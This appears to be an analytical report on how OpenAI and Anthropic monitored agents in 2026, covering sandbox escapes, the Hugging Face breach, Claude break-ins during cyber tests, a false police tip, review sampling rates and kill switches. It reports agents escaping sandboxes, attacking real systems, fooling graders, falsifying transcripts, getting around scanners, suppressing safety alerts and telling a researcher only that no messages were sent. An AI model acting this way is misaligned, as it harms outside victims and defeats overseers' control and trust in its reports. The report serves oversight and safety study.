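The response on 19 July was also slow compared with how fast the agents worked. Five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the evaluation, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials to interfere with the tool.

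ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, and for details of the hack that others could study. OpenAI's technical report only partly met the second request. Forlini found it less technical than Hugging Face's own account and noted that it left out the prompt OpenAI gave its agents. The prompt would show how clearly OpenAI had told the agents what was off limits. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve its internal documents, according to Axios.

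### The records that survived

OpenAI could reconstruct the episode almost minute by minute because it had recorded far more than anyone was reading. Good logs also helped the investigators of Uber's crash, where oversight had been poor too.

The transcripts were the most important record, and Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 of them. They also had a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents. The agents had written these to a server that OpenAI controlled, which in effect archived them. Using both records, the investigators could follow an idea from one agent's reasoning to the board and into the work of hundreds of others.

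This evidence corrected OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. This motive was recorded in the transcripts, whereas the server logs alone would have shown only which files the agents took.

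Older records survived partly because the responders saved the compromised package server's storage on 5 July before rebuilding the server, which cleared the message board from the live system. OpenAI presumably used the saved storage to date the first note on the board to 12 May and an earlier stray file to 20 April. If the responders had wiped the server without saving its storage, much of the evidence about May and June might have been lost. Logs of the agents' web requests covered some of their activity outside the company, and the files on the outside service supplied the link to Hugging Face.

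Wijk and colleagues say their data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, but OpenAI says no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. These statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which copy of the log each one refers to. Checking OpenAI's report was outside the scope of the independent investigation.

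### Replaying the incident with monitors on

Because the transcripts survived, OpenAI could also check what its monitors would have done. In August it said that its current system would have alerted the security team "more than a day" before the breach. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, described a replay of the recorded activity with the company's new monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted staff around 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported.

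The timeline in the technical report roughly fits the 30-hour figure if OpenAI counted from the sandbox escape. OpenAI says an agent broke out of its sandbox and reached the internet on the night of 9 July. Agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, and 30 hours before that is 22:38 on 9 July. If OpenAI had counted from the first internet access on 8 July, the warning would have come about three days before the extraction. The alert that actually exposed the agents came more than nine days after the 9 July escape.

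OpenAI ran this test itself. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, noted that nobody had published an independent validation, and none has turned up. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring, but only the version in use until 21 July, before the company expanded it.

The replay result may also reflect hindsight. During its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. If the system in the replay included those improvements, the result would still show that the monitors can catch a repeat of July, but it would be weaker evidence that they can catch a different kind of escape. A real case from September is better evidence of that. By OpenAI's account, the monitors flagged another agent's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes.

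A replay also cannot show how staff would have responded to an alert. When they received one on 27 June, they investigated it competently and let the run continue. Thirty hours is enough time to stop an evaluation if the person on call believes the alert. The replay figures do not include the number of false alarms the same monitors would have raised that week, and those would have affected how seriously staff took the real one.

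It is also uncertain whether monitors would have caught the problem at its origin. Agents built their first message board during training in May, when OpenAI was monitoring many of its frontier training runs. It is unclear from the two August accounts whether the runs where this happened were among those monitored.

### Does an accurate test require the monitors to be off?

OpenAI dropped safeguards for the sake of accuracy, which is a good reason to drop some of them. If a classifier halts half of an agent's attempts, the score measures the model and the classifier together. The company could then badly underestimate what the model would do if a criminal stole it or got past the classifier. Refusals cause the same problem. Standard instructions can also have a large effect. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold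 with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT.

A monitor that only reads is different, because it does not block anything. The best case for leaving it off goes roughly like this.

A model may behave differently if it suspects that someone is watching, and the test then no longer measures its full ability. There is some evidence that such beliefs matter. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that reason a lot about how they are being graded respect warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. ExploitGym is a more direct example, since its agents put great effort into disguising their work from a scorer they thought would read it.

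There are also practical objections to monitoring such a test. A monitor that looks for hacking will raise alerts throughout a hacking test, and staff may soon ignore them. Reading very long transcripts from tens of thousands of agents takes a lot of computing power. Monitoring also usually affects the test itself, because alerts are there so that somebody can stop a run. Long, ambitious runs are the most likely to be stopped, and they may be where a model shows its highest capability.

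The case for keeping the monitor on outweighs these concerns, though they are reasonable. A monitor can read a copy of the transcript without sending anything back to the agent. OpenAI's current monitors run alongside the agents without making them wait, according to Diario TI, and they do not change the rewards a model receives in training. An agent has no obvious way to notice such a monitor during the test. It might still suspect one, but leaving the monitor off does not prevent that. The ExploitGym agents tried to fool a check that OpenAI had never built.

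The lack of monitoring also damaged the measurement it was supposed to protect. ExploitGym is meant to measure what one agent can do alone, but these agents were pooling discoveries across hundreds of runs. Most of the agents on the message board had already got the right flag by cheating, and OpenAI's scorer did not check how they got it. Anyone who took the scores at face value could have credited the models with break-ins they never performed. With a monitor, the researchers would have known which results to throw out.

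To avoid the flood of alerts, the monitor can check whether the agent is attacking its assigned target or something else, instead of treating all hacking as suspicious. This will sometimes be hard to tell, but an attack on another company's servers is a clear case. Stopping the agent at that point barely affects the evaluation's accuracy, because the run is no longer measuring performance on the task. Researchers can report such runs separately.

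OpenAI now seems to agree, since it requires chain-of-thought monitoring in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it still runs capability tests. That doesn't prove that monitoring has no effect on scores. OpenAI could measure the effect directly by running the same model on the same tasks with and without a monitor, which would be fairly cheap for a company that already runs these tests at scale.

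The accuracy argument therefore justifies removing the refusals and classifiers, but not running without a monitor. Similarly, Uber's concern about conflicting brake commands did not explain why it had also silenced the collision warning. If anything, removing the blocks made monitoring more important, because OpenAI had taken persistent models, made them more willing to hack, given some of them impossible tasks and left the sandbox as the main barrier between them and everyone else. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published that November, concluded that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

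## Anthropic's cyber evaluations in 2026: logs kept, few reviewed

Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own hacking tests for similar incidents. By the next day it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor the two victims it managed to reach had previously noticed the break-ins.

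Anthropic had the evidence in its files all along. It also had a system for reviewing transcripts like these, but the system picked out very few of them.

### Three break-ins in six runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) traces all three incidents to tests by Irregular, an outside company that builds evaluations and helps to run them. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into another machine to get a flag like those in ExploitGym. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. As in OpenAI's test, the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions.

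The most damaging case involved Claude Opus 4.7, whose fictional target happened to share a name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and broke into it, taking credentials and gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it worked out that the company was real but never stopped because of it. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic reported that the model had also deleted records, which the July post left out.

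Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry programmers use to install Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.

The third, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then identified the target as real and stopped. The stop may have been luck, because the model usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript.

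Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the search began, and contacted Irregular and the victims on 27 July. It wrote that real-time monitoring or a more thorough review of the transcripts and network logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

### What the number 141,006 counts

Anthropic selected 141,006 runs to search because they were runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access". It also wrote that most of its cyber evaluations take place in environments with no internet connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) correctly presented the figure as the number of runs reviewed. The blogger thezvi, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, instead took it as the number of times that the test environment had full, open internet access.

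The July post does not give the number of runs with a working connection. At least six had one, since six runs led to the three break-ins, and the total could be far higher.

Assuming that Claude was online in all 141,006 runs is a mistake that understates how often it attacked real organisations when it could. Attacks in six of 141,006 online runs would be a rate of about one in 23,500. If only a few hundred runs were online, the rate would be closer to one in a hundred. Outsiders can't calculate the actual rate without knowing how many runs were online.

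### A one in 500 chance of review

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, a 186-page assessment of the dangers its models pose, explains how the company normally reviews transcripts. It came out on 14 August and covers events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report also disclosed a different lapse, the one described in that title, which lasted eleven months.

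According to Diario TI (2026), Anthropic's review system relies on offline monitoring by AI models that are weaker than the ones they watch. Anthropic says most of its high-risk internal use happens where these monitors operate, but it publishes no percentages. For some of the traffic, including the cyber evaluations that led to the break-ins, the system reviews only a 0.2 percent sample.

Anthropic acknowledged this gap in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from 31 August 2026. It had spent months extending its monitoring of internal agents, but that work "missed" evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. Anthropic had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

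The calculation for the invented lab, which read 5 percent of its transcripts, works here too, with 0.998 in place of 0.95. It assumes that the system picks each transcript independently.

| Transcripts in which the event appears | Chance that at least one gets a review |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.6% |
| 7 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 346 | 50% |
| 1,500 | 95% |

Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, which brought the total to seven runs. On these assumptions, its routine reviews had about a 1.4 percent chance of including at least one of the seven. To have a 50 percent chance, it would have needed to review about 9.4 percent of the transcripts, nearly fifty times as many.

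Real sampling may be better or worse than this. A lab might pick more of the transcripts that look risky, which would improve the odds of review. It might also pick whole batches of runs, in which case either all or none of Opus 4.7's four attacks on the same company would be reviewed, and the chance of review would be 0.2 percent instead of 0.8 percent.

What the system samples also matters. The runs with break-ins lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so each probably contained many exchanges between the model and its tools. If a run has 500 exchanges and the system samples each one separately, the chance that it picks at least one is about 63 percent, but that exchange could easily come from a stretch in which Claude was just reading a manual.

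A review can also miss the problem. Anthropic tested its new after-the-fact monitors on the transcripts and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The old system might well have passed that transcript too, even if it had happened to pick it for review in the spring or summer.

The sample was more likely to reveal the open internet connection than to reveal the break-ins. A misconfiguration can affect many runs, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. A reviewer needs only one of these runs to see that a supposedly sealed machine is online, but has to be told to check for that.

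### When a small sample is enough

Sampling 0.2 percent of a company's traffic is a sensible way to learn about common behaviour. If Claude had misbehaved in one percent of the 141,006 runs, or about 1,410, the sample would have had a 94 percent chance of including at least one of them.

This bears on the main argument of the Risk Report, which thezvi (2026) goes through claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic separates misalignment that appears across many situations from misalignment that depends on a particular context. It thinks its models are very unlikely to have a severe, undiscovered form of the first kind. It also expects little harm from the second kind, but with less confidence. A small random sample gives real support to the claim about widespread misalignment but almost none to the claim about narrow contexts. The break-ins happened in a very narrow context, where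 a model had orders to hack, no working safeguards and an internet connection it was not supposed to have.

Anthropic argues that its monitoring would reveal models that were badly out of control. Thezvi asks how the company can be sure, given that it noticed nothing until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. He repeats the misreading of the 141,006 figure, but his objection doesn't depend on it.

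The office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, made much the same complaint in a follow-up letter to Anthropic. The earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months, and nothing in the company's response suggested that its own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic calls its search "proactive", which is fair in that the victims had not complained, but it started looking only after a competitor's models had made the news.

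### Searching again

Anthropic first used AI agents to search the transcripts so that it could disclose any incidents soon, but the agents overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. It contained a record of a fourth break-in, which had been available for about seven months. In that run, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside organisations after it was unable to abort its task.

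Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs, the logs of helper agents and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent of the total, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

A random 0.2 percent sample of the same transcripts would have contained about 960,000 and would almost certainly have missed all seven runs. The targeted search involved reading about ten times as many transcripts and found all seven. This somewhat weakens the argument that a company lacks the resources to examine everything, because it can run a quick check on every transcript and closely read only those the check flags.

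But Anthropic knew by then what to look for. A search for public web addresses wouldn't find a model that falsified a research result, and before July the company apparently wasn't searching its sealed tests for signs of a connection either. Still, whether the machine contacted the outside world is an obvious thing to check in a test that depends on isolation, and a program could run that check at the end of every test.

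Anthropic had already read the relevant transcripts when it wrote in July that Claude had attacked real systems, mistakenly believing they were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation, admitting that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic also walked back a letter to Congress that had blamed the misconfiguration.

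Anthropic revised its explanation partly because of experiments with the saved transcripts. Staff restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in its run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was not a simulation, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as a mixture of recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. If the company had saved only a summary such as "the model believed it was in a simulation", it would probably have kept its first explanation.

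### Changes in August

By the end of August, Anthropic had built a classifier that monitors evaluations as they run. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models.

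Anthropic asked outside partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow similar rules. Partners should confirm that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, check that the task can be solved, and continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. In their prompts, they should tell the model not to use the internet instead of claiming that it has no access.

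Anthropic tested its new blocking monitors on the incidents and says they reliably catch such behaviour. The company ran this test itself on cases it already knew about, as OpenAI did when it replayed the Hugging Face attack.

Better monitors also create more work for people. Anthropic reported that by the spring it was producing practice tasks for training its models faster than it could vet them, and a person had to judge each task that the software flagged. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training longer than they should have been. Anthropic froze changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. A company that moves from a 0.2 percent sample to full coverage will probably have the same difficulty unless it hires more reviewers or filters alerts better.

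### The tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed four more kinds of unintended behaviour, which it had found in evaluations and internal use. Diario TI reported that they included exploiting flaws in other companies' software and submitting forms on real websites. One of those forms was a false tip about an unsolved murder.

Late on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 opened a page about the case on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reported that the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, from the Greek news site reporter.gr, it asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant, but left the fields for its name and contact details blank.

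Anthropic had instructed Claude to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A monitor that only compared the transcript with those instructions might have found nothing wrong, although almost any human reader would have noticed a problem.

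Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes the department calling the two-month delay "unacceptable". The police also said Anthropic ended the automated test when it discovered the tip, so the test had presumably been able to continue until then. It is unclear whether Anthropic found the tip through the search of 481 million transcripts or in some other way.

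The tip did little damage because the police website's spam filter caught it. Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police learned of the tip only from Anthropic, and then found it in their own records. Both Anthropic and the police therefore had a record of the false tip for more than two months without knowing about it. Anderson also reported a separate case in which Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before doing so. Anthropic did not name the website.

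Anthropic has since cut live internet access in all its internal evaluations, having previously done so in only some, according to Diario TI. This protects better than reviewing a larger share of transcripts, because it works even if nobody reads them. However, it makes tests of how a model behaves on the web less realistic. The change also doesn't cover internal use, where some of the October cases occurred, or tests by outsiders. In a case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

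### METR's review of the Risk Report

The Risk Report rated the danger from misaligned models as low, a worse rating than Anthropic had given itself in February. In a review of that part of the report, published on 20 October, METR agreed that the risk was low but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards. Diario TI reported that METR also pointed to areas with reduced monitoring coverage and to human reviews that came days late. Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly.

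METR's reasoning makes the low rating less reassuring, because Anthropic keeps building more capable models. The Risk Report already covers an internal-only model that the company considers somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. If safeguards contribute little to the low rating, each new model could raise the risk even if Anthropic's monitoring doesn't get worse.

Reviewing the transcripts days later could not have stopped any of the four break-ins, because the longest run took about 34 hours and the malicious package was on PyPI for only one hour. But if somebody had read the January transcript that same week, Anthropic could have discovered the open connection before the other three incidents.

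## OpenAI's monitoring of the agents its own staff use

While Anthropic reviewed one in 500 transcripts from some of its tests, OpenAI used a monitor to check nearly everything its in-house coding agents did. OpenAI's staff use Codex, the company's coding agent, to write, change and run software. OpenAI began monitoring that work around October 2025 and extended the monitoring to most other internal use of its strongest models during 2026. Even so, in October 2026, two agents doing routine jobs for OpenAI employees weakened the monitoring in software they were working on.

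In November OpenAI said that employees can give the models they use for practical work access to the internet, the workplace chat service Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. Stix and colleagues had found no public evidence in 2025 about what such agents could access.

### Five months and about 1,000 alerts

OpenAI described the monitor in March 2026. The monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's strongest models at the time, to review coding sessions, including everything the agent had seen, its chain of thought and its use of tools. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, the monitor covered about 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic and produced its reviews about 30 minutes after a session.

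In its first five months, OpenAI's monitor read tens of millions of runs, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them because staff had staged bad behaviour to test the system. No real conversation reached the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

Less than 0.1 percent of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, but OpenAI had more than ten million runs, so that could still be 10,000 runs or more. The monitor raised at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 runs it covered, so another 10,000 ordinary runs would probably add one at most. However, OpenAI said the uncovered runs came mainly from bespoke or local setups, which are a likely place for unusual behaviour. An employee who wanted to misuse an agent would also have a reason to do it where the monitor had no coverage.

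The 99.9 percent counted only coding traffic, so it left out evaluations like ExploitGym.

The lack of top-level alerts is good news, though it is hard to say how good. When something happens zero times in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. If the monitor recognised every serious case, zero in ten million runs would put the rate below about three in ten million. If it recognised only one case in ten, the limit would be ten times higher. OpenAI can stage serious cases to estimate how many the monitor misses, but it can't count real ones that nobody noticed.

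### The model OpenAI paused

In the first half of 2026, some OpenAI employees had access to an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. This model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, the model behaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

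In one case, an OpenAI model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which were to post them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked the upload, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published the result. The leak did little harm, but OpenAI could not undo it, because other contestants saw the submission in the short time before OpenAI closed it. Six later record entries cite the submission, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 used its discoveries in another entry.

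In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model found a way around the scanner and openly said so in its reasoning.

The hour explains much of why the tests had missed this. Tests written for short tasks may end before a model has been stuck long enough to start looking for a way around what is blocking it.

OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models were worse at retaining their instructions during long runs, and trained the model to retain them better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole run as it happens. If the model seems to be crossing a boundary, the monitor pauses the session and alerts the user. The March monitor had only reported afterwards.

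When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more bad behaviour. OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity, which was sometimes too lenient. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine, but the command timed out before it did anything. In another, the model connected to other live machines belonging to its user, then tried and failed to enter other employees' machines, with no good reason to do so.

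OpenAI restored limited access some weeks before it published the post. The company argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so companies also need limited and monitored use, with the ability to pause. The episode supports that argument, since OpenAI found the problems while only a few users had the model and it could still be withdrawn. But even this limited use had consequences outside the company.

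OpenAI also wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the monitored deployment since restoring access. On the same day, its security staff discovered what other agents had done to Hugging Face while running in an evaluation that had no such monitor.

### A rule for stopping

In August, OpenAI extended monitoring to more of the work in which models use tools, including reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaced. Staff alerted to a likely breach of a critical security boundary then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they could not, OpenAI expected them to pause the work.

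The rule applied to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that gave tools to models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released, it applied to any use with tools.

The August rule makes doubt a reason to stop a test, whereas in June responders traced a suspicious scan to ExploitGym and let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The rule might not have changed that outcome, because the responders seem to have felt little doubt. Someone who assumes that hacking tests produce scans will call the alert a false alarm well within 30 minutes.

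### Fifteen minutes to notice, two and a half hours to stop

On Sunday 20 September, an agent in a training run was looking for information about a person who had written a blog post. OpenAI had given it a stored copy of the web and meant it to have no live internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the search tool returned unrelated results, so the agent guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and looked for the answer in a stored copy of that benchmark. When that failed too, it tested its network connection and found a gap in OpenAI's filtering that let it reach a public chatbot. It asked the chatbot for the capital of France, got the right answer, and sent 18 more questions, including four about ways to search the web or get further online.

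The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to NDTV Profit. This happened on a weekend, and the response was far better than OpenAI's in July.

OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. When it didn't, staff were confused about whether it should have been stopped at all. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Detection and the first human response took roughly a tenth of the time between the breach and the stop.

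If the August rule applied to this run, as its wording suggests, staff should have paused the run within half an hour unless they could show that the alert was false. They took about two hours longer. The automatic stop failed quietly, which may have made things worse, because anyone who expected it to halt dangerous runs could reasonably have taken a continuing run as a sign that it wasn't dangerous.

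OpenAI's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the work is safe enough to go ahead) for the training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would not resume training the model from the affected run, although the training reward had already penalised the behaviour.

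The company called the escape "a lot less severe" than some earlier incidents, which seems fair for nineteen questions to a chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, emphasised that it was the first known escape since OpenAI tightened its security in August, and concluded that those measures were insufficient. He was right about the sandbox, though the monitoring had improved a lot. Kahn also reported that the research firm Transluce AI had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend. OpenAI had not responded to questions about it. If Transluce is right, it would be useful to know whether the monitors flagged that agent too.

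The Tribune reported that the pause lasted 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access for the models, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

### What OpenAI monitored by November

At the end of October, OpenAI set out its coverage by model and type of work.

| Models | What OpenAI monitors |
|---|---|
| At least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | Every run of reinforcement learning, every evaluation and every environment where the model runs with tools |
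| More capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking | Most work, including training and evaluations |
| Any model used through Codex inside the company | All traffic |

On 18 November, OpenAI added that it monitored frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools. The attack on Hugging Face came from an evaluation rather than an internal deployment, but the August rule already covered evaluations that gave tools to models as capable as the ones involved. "Most" in the table is harder to assess, since it could mean 60 percent or 99 percent. Outside testers also found gaps in coverage, which OpenAI says it has fixed.

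For much of its staff's work with agents, OpenAI first screens the model's internal activity with classifiers that need little compute. An AI reviewer then reads what they flag plus a random 5 percent of the rest, and an investigating agent reconstructs suspicious cases. For sensitive work, another automated check compares those cases with network logs before a person is alerted. Codex traffic and training runs for the strongest models skip the classifiers and go straight to the AI reviewer.

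High-priority security alerts typically reach members of the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the first alert, but NDTV Profit reports that this requires paging to be enabled. Without paging, nobody sees an alert until they look for it. Even with paging on, OpenAI immediately pages its security team only for alerts at the highest severity level, P0. Lower-level alerts could go unread overnight or through a weekend, although somebody was available on a Sunday in the September case.

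The responders examine the evidence and the affected systems, then contain the problem. Some critical alerts can pause the agent's work automatically while the responders investigate. When people outside the company use its agents, OpenAI does not routinely pass flagged cases to its own reviewers, partly for privacy reasons. Instead, the system may pause the conversation and leave the user to decide. Business customers can also arrange for alerts to go to their own security teams.

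After September, OpenAI also needed a dependable way to stop a run. On 9 November it announced Control Room, a central service that every research job must register with. Raj (2026) described the steps in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job receives an identification number and sends it with each request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If someone has ordered the job to stop, the engine gives it no more output.

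The refusal takes effect within 35 seconds of the order, because the engine stores permissions briefly instead of checking them on every request. If Control Room fails, the engine refuses all requests, so nobody can keep a job running by disabling the service. The Insider reported that this already applied to research on frontier models and would reach other research within days. It also reported that a monitor can order a stop without waiting for a person, and that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system.

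A 35-second shutdown would have been much faster than September's two and a half hours, but only once somebody had decided to stop the run. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quoted OpenAI on the confusion over that decision, which a faster shutdown doesn't resolve. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* noted that the job's own software may keep running after it loses access to the model. A program that an agent has already started could therefore presumably continue. CIOL also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how often it had used Control Room, how many false alarms had led to a stop, or any independent test results.

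### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the models being monitored. That is a lot for a company that could use the same computing power for research or customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted by thezvi that the company had moved "a lot of compute" to the new monitoring systems. The computing power needed for monitoring also grows as the models do more work. Transformer had reported the hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's computing power that goes to writing internal code, all of which has to be monitored.

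Sampling is the obvious way to save money. If the cost is proportional to the amount read, a monitor that reads one run in ten adds about 2 percent to costs instead of 20. At the 0.2 percent rate that Anthropic used for its hacking tests, it would add 0.04 percent. Developers see the saving right away but may never learn what they missed in the unread runs.

A second drawback is delay. Help Net Security's August article reported that the wider security measures had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, and that many jobs were still waiting for OpenAI to upgrade their environments. The 30-minute rule adds to the delays, because an alert that takes 40 minutes to dismiss can halt a sound training run. It also puts pressure on the person on call to decide quickly that an alert is false, because doing so avoids the halt.

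False alarms also take up reviewers' time. Ten million runs over five months is about 67,000 a day. If a monitor wrongly sent one in 1,000 of them to a person, reviewers would get 67 false alarms a day, which would take over eleven hours to check at ten minutes each. The 1,000 or so moderate alerts that OpenAI reported in March come to about seven a day, which a small team can manage. A lower threshold would probably catch more misbehaviour, but it would also give reviewers more alerts to read.

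OpenAI has adjusted this balance in both directions. It made the first monitor for its long-running model cautious, then reduced needless interruptions without, it says, weakening the safeguards. In the October system, it set the first classifiers to catch as much as possible and accepted more false alarms, which later stages can discard before they reach a person.

Researchers from the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI studied how such pressures build up. Their analysis, which Help Net Security covered in June, applied three methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a generic AI developer based on disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They expected monitoring to weaken through small decisions that each seem sensible, such as trimming a rule that has never flagged anything real, granting one more exception to a permission, or leaving review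 requirements unchanged as the amount of code grows. Alert fatigue, productivity and growing trust in the agents all encourage less monitoring.

By that reasoning, OpenAI's top-level alert was at risk in March, because it had gone five months without a real case and a manager looking for savings might ask why the company was paying for it. But five months without a real case doesn't show that the alert is unnecessary.

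The analysis used public descriptions of how these companies are supposed to work, so it can't show that any of this happened at OpenAI. Its method also assumed that people were trying to do their jobs well under pressure, which the researchers acknowledged doesn't hold if an agent is actively working against its controls.

### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

On Saturday 3 October, an OpenAI researcher asked an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to create evaluation tasks from employees' feedback in a Slack channel. The agent was not to post in Slack while it searched. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

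The software that the agent was working on had its own misalignment monitor, which stalled. The agent considered whether the ban on messages also covered automatic safety alerts and correctly decided that it did not. A subagent, a helper assigned part of the job, agreed and warned against silencing the alerts. The first agent then reversed its decision and ordered the subagent to suppress them. The subagent did so, and also allowed results to be saved only if the alerts were suppressed. The monitor continued to record its findings, but nobody received them. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

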